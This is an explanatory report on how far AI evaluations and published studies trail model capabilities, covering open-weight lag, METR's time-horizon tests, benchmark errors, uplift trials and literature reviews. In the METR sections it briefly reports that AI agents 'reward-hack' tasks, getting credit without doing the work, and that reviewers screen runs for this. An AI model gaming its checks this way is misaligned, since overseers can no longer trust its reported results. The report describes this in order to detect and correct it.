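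*How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the delay by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the delay, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. Such faults probably don't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the model itself on rented servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check.

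The estimated delay also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level unless the evidence shows that it is worse, which is harder to show when scores are uncertain. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the delay grows from four months to six. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The best open-weight models trailed by 8 ECI points on average, and Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to about seven months.

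Analysts using the same scores can get different delays if they count from different dates. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, just above GPT-5's 150.0. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, it took more than eight months to match that model's ability. Counting from November 2025, when Google released the higher-scoring Gemini 3 Pro, the leaders had been ahead of Kimi K2.6's level for five months.

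The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so Epoch AI separately estimated the lag for models that fit on one consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. These trailed the best models by six to seven months on two question sets and a combined index, and by about 12 months in a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch warns that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the practical delay may be longer. The estimate also assumes fairly short texts, because long reasoning takes up more memory and leaves room only for a smaller model.

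### The window for assessment

These delays limit how long testers have to examine an ability before it becomes hard to contain. The assessment window can be defined as:

**assessment window = time until cheap copies exist − time needed for a test**

Both times run from the day the public first gets access. The testing time includes any months before someone starts a test. The window is negative when cheap copies arrive before the result. The table shows the window in months for three delays and three testing times.

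| Cheap copies exist after | Test takes 3 months | Test takes 6 months | Test takes 10 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 months | +1 | −2 | −6 |
| 8 months | +5 | +2 | −2 |
| 12 months | +9 | +6 | +2 |

A six-month test ends two months too late if the delay is four months, as Epoch estimates, but two months early if it is eight months, as CAISI estimates. Whether there is any time to act can therefore depend on the choice of benchmarks. Step-by-step prompting took more than a year to get its first systematic test, which would have been too late on every row of the table.

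The window is more likely to be positive when a suitable test already exists. CAISI had benchmarks ready to run, so it was able to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and publish the results on 1 May. Evaluators have to develop a new test before they can measure an unfamiliar ability.

Even if a test finishes before copies appear, the time left may be too short to prepare. Pilz and colleagues describe the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users as a critical period in which society can prepare. Governments could use it to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, for example, or pay for software that finds security holes before attackers do. If copies take four months and the test takes three, governments have one month to do this. A result that arrives after a model's weights are public can still help them choose defences, but it is too late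 to influence the decision to publish.

How soon a new ability becomes affordable depends on the user. A criminal group that can rent servers can use a large open-weight model on the day of its release, while a hobbyist with one graphics card may have to wait months longer for the same ability.

### Why a release of weights can't be undone

A developer that runs a model on its own servers processes every request, so it can add a filter, raise the price, ban a customer or switch the model off. If testers find a dangerous ability after release, the developer can withdraw access the same day.

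The weights of an open-weight model are a file of numbers. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run the model without contacting the developer, and can copy it for others. The developer can delete the download page and publish a safer version, but people who have the old file don't have to delete it or install the new one. A government could make possession illegal, but it would still have to find every copy. Under Epoch's assumptions, a compressed model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

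This permanence also helps testing. Independent researchers can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission and repeat an old experiment years later on exactly the same model. When only the developer runs a model, they depend on the company to keep it available. Pilz and colleagues propose giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers, which would keep much of this benefit. The developer would also keep control of the model as long as nobody leaked or stole the weights.

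### What stays expensive or out of reach

The cost of a fixed level of performance falls quickly, but the cost of the best performance available may not. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period they studied, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. For some models, a full run of the software test SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, an answer that takes 10 million tokens costs about $35. A company would pay that to solve a valuable problem, but a student wouldn't pay it for help with a homework question. A job that needs 100 such attempts costs about $3,500.

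High prices can give testers time to study a new ability before most people use it, but testers pay the same prices, which university groups often can't afford. A lower price removes only one obstacle to use, so adoption may still be slow.

Developers also keep some abilities from the public for reasons of safety, business or competition. Epoch AI's four-month figure therefore measures how far open-weight models are behind the best closed models Epoch AI could score. Open-weight models are further behind the best models that exist. Restricting a release can give testers more time, but it doesn't stop the access effect, because each year other developers need less money to train a model of similar performance, and one of them may publish it.

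## Why tests take months to build and run

Running an existing test takes days or weeks. Building a new one can take most of a year, and so can a trial that compares people who use AI with people who don't. METR's time-horizon evaluation is a useful example of the full process because METR has described the steps and published its corrections.

METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

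**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (log(horizon) − log(human time))))**

The slope is how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks the agent can do, not how long it works on them.

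### Seeing the need and writing the tasks

Work on a new test starts when someone sees that the old ones aren't enough. For an unsuspected ability, such as step-by-step prompting in 2020, noticing this can take more than a year. METR had a clearer signal in its own results. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that the latest models could do all but relatively few of its tasks, and it made harder ones a priority. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, nearly ten months later. That is how long the public waited after METR announced the problem, but it isn't an exact measure of building time, because METR also had other work to do.

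The tasks are hard to write because most real work depends on things a newcomer doesn't know, such as earlier conversations or the history of a piece of software. METR's tasks have to be self-contained, so that an agent and a hired professional start with the same information. They also need a definition of success that a program can check. To write a 100-hour task, someone has to devise a single problem whose later parts depend on what the solver learned from the earlier ones. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each do one.

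### Checking the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) described METR's first suite, which had 170 tasks. The January 2026 version had 228. METR added 73 tasks that had passed its quality checks from HCAST, a larger collection of its own. It also removed 15 of the original tasks and changed 53, so it had to correct or discard 40% of a suite it had already used in published research. For 13 of the changed tasks, METR revised only its estimate of how long a human would take. The other problems were mostly confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that were easy to "reward-hack" (get credit for without doing the work).

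Other well-known benchmarks have had similar problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Some of the errors may have been small, but when the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as a mistake. If a fifth of a test's answer key were wrong, a perfect model would score 80%, and readers might mistake that for the model's limit.

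OpenAI found this kind of hidden limit in SWE-bench Verified, which developers had used for years to compare models. The Decoder describes the company's audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. At least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, were therefore faulty. A model that scored in the mid-80s might already have solved nearly every problem whose tests accept correct solutions. The share of faulty problems is probably lower among the other 362, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed.

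Reviewers find some errors in a benchmark only after models become good at it. When a weak model fails a problem, the obvious explanation is that the problem is too hard for it, but when several strong models fail the same problem and solve harder ones, reviewers have a reason to check the problem itself for mistakes. A benchmark's builders can hire more reviewers before release, but they can't make this comparison until strong enough models exist.

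### Timing skilled people

METR measures how long a task takes people by hiring professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and asking them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

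This is practical for a task that takes 20 minutes. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Three successful attempts at each of the other 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, which METR paid software developers in a trial described below, that comes to about $94,000, plus the cost of failed attempts.

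Measuring those times would improve estimates of what a model can do today more than estimates of how fast models are improving. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the estimated time for the best horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and distort both kinds of estimate.

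Even perfectly measured human times would not always show which tasks are harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared human time with the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

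### Running and scoring

Once the tasks exist, METR can test a new model fairly quickly, though the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access and try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in the main set. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to start again. Programs and people then search the results for reward hacking, and several reviewers check the suspicious runs.

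METR doesn't have the capacity to do this for every model. Its list of recent models without a published horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

This speed depends on automatic scoring, which limits what METR can test. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work because a program has to be able to mark the result. METR shares some of this concern, and found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

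The November update includes tasks that need human judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Rating this kind of work takes up the time of the same experts who build new tests. The result is also evidence that the models METR tried couldn't yet take over the design work, although they can already help run and score tests.

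### When models outgrow a test

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If the agent passes most of the longest tasks, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 60 hours fit the results almost equally well. Adding long tasks narrows the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the first suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. With the January suite, which had 31 such tasks, it was 2.3 times the estimate.

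Analysts' small decisions also start to matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

The warning stood for more than six months, until the November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is right, the best models could already complete tasks much longer than 16 hours by the time METR could measure them.

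Harder tests have become too easy for models even sooner than the test builders expected. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its most difficult level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the original tier had 50 problems and the corrected one had 43, but the corrections can't explain a rise that large.

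*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes another case, in which models had to complete tasks without first writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted a 50% horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes within months. The researchers could confidently place its horizon only between eight minutes and an hour, because the model had nearly saturated their tasks.

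### A laboratory trial with novices

None of these tests measures what people can do with a model's help. The most direct way to measure this is a randomised trial. Researchers choose at random who may use AI, so the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in biology between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups of nearly equal size, one working with AI models and the other with the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the whole process, which was the trial's main outcome.

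Such small numbers leave a wide range of possible effects. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, so AI could have cut the novices' chances to a fifth or almost tripled them. A trial would need about 640 people, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

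Hong and colleagues combined the results of the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to analyze. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval was wide and included the possibility of no benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned outcome would have been.

The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned many novices into competent virologists. It also shows why written tests can't replace laboratory work. AI clearly helped the non-experts in the UK institute's study write protocols, but a person with a good protocol still has to keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong. The trial gives no direct evidence about later models. A newer model might diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, or it might only give better written advice that novices still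 can't carry out. Only another trial could show which. Developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last experiments.

### When nobody wants to work without AI

A trial of this kind needs a comparison group that does without AI, and wide access makes such a group harder to find. One problem is that its members may use AI anyway. If they do, and everyone benefits equally, the measured effect shrinks in a simple way:

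**measured effect = true effect × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the comparison group)**

Suppose AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and everyone in the AI group uses it, but so do 40% of the comparison group. The measured difference between the groups would then be 12 points. Researchers would need about 2.8 times as many participants to detect that difference as reliably as a 20-point one. They can prevent some of the comparison group's AI use by supervising people closely, but they can't remove what participants have already learned from AI at home.

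METR ran into a different problem when people avoided the comparison group altogether. Its first productivity trial, which ran from February to June 2025, studied experienced contributors to open-source software. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 16 developers took part. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

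METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. It published figures from the trial in February 2026 but called them an unreliable signal (METR, 2026).

| | Trial of early 2025 | Trial begun in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 from the first trial, 47 new) |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time per task with AI (confidence interval) | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning developers: −18% (−38% to +9%); new developers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

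Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, an average saving of 25%. If the developer holds those 30 back from the trial, it will find a saving of only 10%, even if everyone follows the rules and every measurement is exact. Recruiting more developers who do the same would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

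METR thinks that its estimates probably understate how much AI helps, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it regards the trial as only very weak evidence for the size of the change. Measuring the effect was also difficult because developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task had taken, and some developers chose different kinds of work when they had AI.

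METR has proposed several alternatives, each with its own weakness. Researchers could assign each developer, rather than each task, to an AI or no-AI group. Developers could then no longer hold back selected tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing what to work on, but those tasks may not resemble their normal work. Questionnaires don't need a comparison group, but developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower.

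### What more money and staff would change

More money would shorten some of these delays. Extra staff could test the models that METR has to skip, and extra reviewers could catch confusing instructions and scoring errors before release. The $94,000 for human timing is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. With enough funding and laboratory space, researchers could run a biology trial with 640 participants, although the cells would still take as long to grow.

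Money would help less with the missing comparison group. METR thinks its lower pay contributed to the problem, and it is considering shorter trials with higher rates. But it believes the main cause was that developers expected more from AI. One participant said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. At $50 an hour, doing such a task by hand would have earned them about $1,000 instead of $100, but they still didn't want to risk having to do it. A much higher rate might change some minds, but it could also attract people who differ from the heavy users METR most wants to study.

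A larger budget also cannot make one person finish a long task faster. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. Suppose a team starts when the best horizon is 16 hours, takes ten months to build a test, and wants the test to last a year after that. If the trend continues, the horizon will double five and a half times in those 22 months and reach about 720 hours, so the team needs tasks that take a skilled person 18 weeks of full-time work. Even if it hired 50 people to attempt them at the same time, it would wait at least 18 weeks for the first measured result, and longer if the attempts exposed a fault in the task. It could avoid the wait only by estimating the human times, as METR did for 26 of its 31 longest tasks in January.

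## How far published evidence trails the models in use

Evaluation lag ends with the first systematic public measurement, but few people read that measurement. A doctor who wants to know whether chatbots can diagnose a rash will probably look for published studies, which may describe a model that developers surpassed long ago. Even if a developer publishes a good test on release day, so that the evaluation lag is zero, the published evidence can still be out of date because researchers may keep testing the same model for years while newer ones replace it.

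Two large reviews measured how far the academic literature lags behind current AI models. One compared the abilities of the models researchers tested with those of the best models available, and the other measured the age of the models in medical research.

### Distance from the best public model

For *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates. A language model read each title and abstract and admitted 18,574 papers, which had to test a named model on an applied task and report a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. For each paper, they calculated a gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

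**ECI gap = score of the best public model when the tests ran − score of the best model the paper tested**

In the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the models tested trailed the best model then available by a median of 10.45 points. About 17% of the papers tested the best model, while a quarter tested models at least 16.72 points behind it. The best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress.

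The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, but not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for those published in 2024 and 14.01 for later ones. The choice of models probably explains these changes. In 2023 researchers most often tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that scores 12.63 points below GPT-4. In 2024 they most often tested GPT-4, which was still close to the best. In 2025 and early 2026 they most often tested GPT-4o, from May 2024, and GPT-4, although much stronger models had come out by then. Because the average growth rate is a linear trend fitted to a gap that fell and then rose, forecasters shouldn't extend it far into the future.

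Some of the gap comes from researchers' choice of model rather than the passage of time. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same developer, released within about three months of it, was already available. In 2,588 of these, they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4. A team may choose the weaker model because it is cheaper or more widely used. Gringras and Salahshoor did not estimate how much cost, access and slow publication each contribute to the gap. They had planned to repeat the analysis against the best affordable model, but they had no record of past prices. The gap is therefore a limited measure of how far evidence trails the models in use, because a study of a cheap model is still current for a hospital that uses that model, even if stronger ones exist.

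### What guessed dates do to the result

Among 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could search for a testing date, only 18.4% gave one. For all the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

The assumed test date has a large effect on the calculated gap because the best public score keeps rising. Suppose it rises by one point a month, and a paper published in December reports tests of a model that was the best available in January. If the tests ran in January, the gap is zero. Assuming they ran in June gives a gap of 5 points, and assuming December gives 11.

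| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Average growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Only 746 papers both gave a usable date and tested a model that has an ECI score. Their median gap was 3.52 points, which is a third of the main result and corresponds to between three and four months of progress.

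One possible reason is that 180 days is too short. If researchers typically ran their tests a year before publication, the main analysis compares their models with competitors that did not yet exist. The median falls to 3.83 points in the last row of the table, which seems to support this, but that row probably understates the gap. For 5,359 papers, the tested model was less than a year old at publication, so the rule sets the test date to the model's release date. Few teams finish their tests on release day, when a model is at its most competitive.

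The 746 papers also differ from the rest. They all have an accessible full text, and such papers are more often from 2023 and 2024 and less often from 2026. The median gap was smallest in 2024. Medical papers gave a date 28% of the time and programming papers 5%. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful about which model they choose. One could separate these explanations by hiding the stated dates of the 746 papers, applying the 180-day rule to them as well, and seeing how much their gap grows.

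Assuming that tests were run 180 days before publication also distorts the comparison between journal articles and preprints. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints. Researchers can post a preprint within weeks of finishing their tests, so the assumption probably dates preprint tests too early and makes their gap look too small.

The gap stayed positive under every assumption and on two other scales of model ability. Its size is much less certain, so anyone who cites the 10.45 points should also cite the 180 days.

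### The age of models in medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured time instead of ability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, dated January 2023 to June 2026. The literature grew from 52 records in the first quarter of that period to 2,346 in the last. They then calculated a lag for the 5,775 records that named a model they could date:

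**lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the newest release in any model family named**

A model family here means a line of products such as GPT-4 or Claude. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in spring 2026.

Some increase in the lag was inevitable, because it grows by one quarter every quarter when researchers keep testing a model that gets no further releases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept the mix of model families they used in 2023. The mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters, growing by 0.753 quarters per quarter instead of the actual 0.329. They concluded that researchers' moves to newer models had offset 56% of that growth.

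The figures depend on a table of release dates that the team compiled by hand, and the table seems to have missed several recent releases. Its last entry for DeepSeek is from early 2025, so a June 2026 paper that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released that April, would get a lag of five quarters instead of zero. The table also lists Kimi as discontinued since 2023, although Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. These omissions make the latest figures too high.

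Another choice makes the figures too low. A paper that names GPT-4 gets the release date of the newest GPT-4 version available at publication, even if the researchers used the original. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed that every paper had used the oldest version instead, the lag grew about twice as fast. The true average could therefore be above or below 18 months.

### Why randomised trials tested older models

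Randomised trials give the most reliable evidence of whether a tool helps patients or doctors, but they made up only 84 of the 11,628 records. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters (21 months) before publication, compared with one quarter for preprints.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date mainly because of which models researchers choose, rather than the time it takes to recruit participants and follow them up. Of the 58 trials that named a datable model, 36 (62%) tested a model family they call discontinued, meaning it had no release in 2024 or later, compared with 16% of preprints. The other 22 trials had almost the same lag as ordinary empirical studies, with an estimated difference of 0.02 quarters (confidence interval −0.50 to 0.55). Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that future trials could allow for replacing the model.

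The study acknowledges that 22 trials are too few to rule out a smaller effect of duration. Its method of dating models is a more serious problem because it can hide a long trial. Suppose researchers test the original GPT-4 in 2023 and publish in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 one quarter before that publication, and the study counts both models as one family. It would therefore give the trial a lag of one quarter, although the model tested was ten quarters old. Half of the 22 trials named GPT-4.

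Classifying model families as current or discontinued also relies on hindsight. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in February 2023 was using the newest model in ChatGPT, but if the trial took two years to appear, the study classifies it as a test of a discontinued family. The delay then looks like a poor choice of model. The study puts this trial in the same category as one whose team chose GPT-3.5 in 2025, when the model was already old.

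Old model families account for most of the measured difference between trials and other studies, but the result doesn't show whether the researchers could have avoided them. Finding out would require a record of which models were available on the day each trial enrolled its first participant. The size of the difference is also uncertain. At the median, trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than ordinary empirical studies did, after adjusting for publication date. The difference in averages was only 1.57 quarters, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

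### Papers that mention only "ChatGPT"

OpenAI has changed the model inside ChatGPT many times, so a paper that names only "ChatGPT" could describe a test of GPT-3.5 in 2023 or of GPT-5 in late 2025. Both reviews treat such papers as tests of GPT-3.5, which makes the evidence look older than it is if the researchers used a newer model.

In *Frontier Lag*, this affects the 1,897 papers whose main model is an unspecified "ChatGPT". The median gap depends on how the analysis treats them:

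| Treatment of unspecified "ChatGPT" | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (main analysis) | 10.45 |
| GPT-4o for tests after its release in May 2024 | 9.01 |
| Leave out every paper that mentions it | 7.49 |
| Best model available in ChatGPT on any plan at the time | 2.21 |

Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full texts for the actual model and found it in 189 papers. The gap was smaller than they had assumed in 119 of them, the same in 70, and larger in none, so their assumption exaggerates the gap. The median stayed at 10.45 points when they used the actual models in the analysis, but this is weak reassurance because the correction changed fewer than 1% of the papers in the sample.

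The last row of the table errs in the other direction, because researchers often didn't have or didn't choose the best version. Of 75 papers with tests dated after GPT-4o's release, 46 used an older model. If the papers that named their model in the full text resemble those that never did, the corrected median is probably between 9 and 10.45 points. Papers that specify only "ChatGPT" would then inflate the gap modestly, and by less than the guessed dates might.

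The medical study is more exposed to this problem. It classifies 2,070 records, more than a third of those with a lag, under GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, and their median lag is eight quarters. A "ChatGPT" paper published in spring 2026 is assigned a lag of 13 quarters, but the correct lag would be two if its researchers had used GPT-5.2. Each 10% of a quarter's papers misclassified this way would add 1.1 quarters to that quarter's mean lag.

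The study's text patterns for finding model names could also misclassify papers that do give a version. As published, they match GPT-4 only where "GPT" begins a word, so an abstract that writes "ChatGPT-4o" but never "GPT-4o" on its own would count as a test of GPT-3.5. Some of the 36 trials of discontinued model families may have been misclassified this way.

This can't explain the whole trend. Bin Tareaf and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the 3,468 records that named a family with a release in 2024 or later, which excludes all papers that mention only ChatGPT. The lag still grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter, or about three quarters over the whole period, compared with a little over four in the full sample. The gaps in the release table affect the smaller sample too, so this lower estimate may still be somewhat too high.

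### Conclusions about "AI" in general

An old test does little harm if readers know which model it describes. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) instead state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. They had a language model classify all the abstracts, then corrected its results using 231 papers that two people had also classified. The estimate would be 50.2% with one person's labels and 58.6% with the other's. The odds of an abstract generalising this way rose by 23% with each year of publication.

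Suppose a team tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, without web search or step-by-step reasoning, and the abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A hospital manager who reads it in 2026 may reject a product built on a much stronger model. Reading the full paper might not help, since only 21.2% of 524 papers on models with an optional reasoning mode reported whether the mode was on.

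This is not a reason to dismiss every negative finding. Papers with negative conclusions did not test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any experiments, so nobody knows how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. A positive finding can also go out of date, for instance if a developer replaces a model that gave cautious medical advice with one that doesn't.

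### What developers publish themselves

Developers can test a model before anyone else, so their own reports could in principle remove much of the delay. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, for information on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Forecasts of social impact need information on these topics too, though most of them are not capabilities.

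The developers' reports covered these topics thinly, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. Of the 248 later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who tested both their own models and other companies'. The public therefore learned much of what is known about these effects only after someone outside the company had studied a released model.

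Some evidence may never become public unless the developer publishes it. Outsiders can test a public model for bias, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from or what the company paid for computing and moderation. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, developers indicated that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped people adopt the product or a rule required them.

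A missing publication doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. A company may know from its bills how much electricity a training run used, or may have tested for bias and kept the result private. The way researchers collect reports can also create apparent gaps. Reuel and colleagues included outsiders' academic papers only if they were peer-reviewed. They also excluded joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because those cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. Their counts are good evidence of what the public could read about seven topics, but not of how much testing companies did.

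### Whether the figures can be compared

The three studies measure different things, and none of them measures evaluation lag.

| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Lag* | The best model tested with the best public model, on the assumed or stated test date | Median gap of 10.45 ECI points |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | The newest release of a named model family with the date of publication | Mean lag of 6.08 quarters in spring 2026 |
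| Reuel and colleagues | What developers publish at release with what they and outsiders publish later | Thin reporting by developers, broader coverage by outsiders |

The first two measures can give different results for the same paper. Suppose a team tests the best public model in the month of its release and publishes a year later. The ECI gap is zero, because the model was the best when the tests ran, but the lag is four quarters by the medical study's measure. If another team tests a small, cheap model and publishes within the same quarter, the lag is zero but the ECI gap may be large.

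Two studies measure the lag in generations but define a generation differently. Gringras and Salahshoor describe the median paper as almost one generation behind, where a generation is about 12 ECI points. The medical study found that randomised trials were 2.81 generations behind, but it divided the history of language models into six generations by release date. The trials are therefore not necessarily almost three times as far behind as the median paper.

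The best comparison uses the analysis in *Frontier Lag* that assumes no time between test and publication, which gives a gap of 14.84 points. That is too high for the day of the tests, but for nearly all the papers it is the gap on the day of publication, and calculating it requires no guess about when the tests ran. At 12.5 points a year, the gap equals about 14 months of progress. That is not far from the 18 months in medicine, though the medical figure is a mean for a single quarter and the *Frontier Lag* figure is a median across several years and many fields.

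The gap on publication day is more useful to a reader than the gap on the day of the tests, and the gap keeps growing after publication. If the best score kept rising at the same rate, a paper that was 14.84 points behind at publication would be about 40 points behind two years later, when other papers and policy reports might still cite it.

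## Abilities that spread before anyone had measured them

The studies in the last section were out of date by the time people read them, but some abilities came into wide use before any study of them existed. Four dates matter in each of the five cases below: when the public got access, when use became wide, when someone published a systematic measurement, and when a company, school or government first responded. It also matters whether earlier research had shown that the ability was coming. If it had, better tests alone would not have prevented the delay, because people were overlooking the results that already existed.

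### Face-swapped video

A deepfake, in the original sense, is a video in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) explains how the first popular version worked. An autoencoder is a program that learns to compress pictures of a face and then rebuild them. The user trains two, one on person A and one on person B. Both use the same compressing half, which learns what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as lighting and expression. Each has its own rebuilding half, which learns the features of one face. To make the swap, the user compresses a frame that shows A and rebuilds it with B's half, which produces B's face with A's expression.

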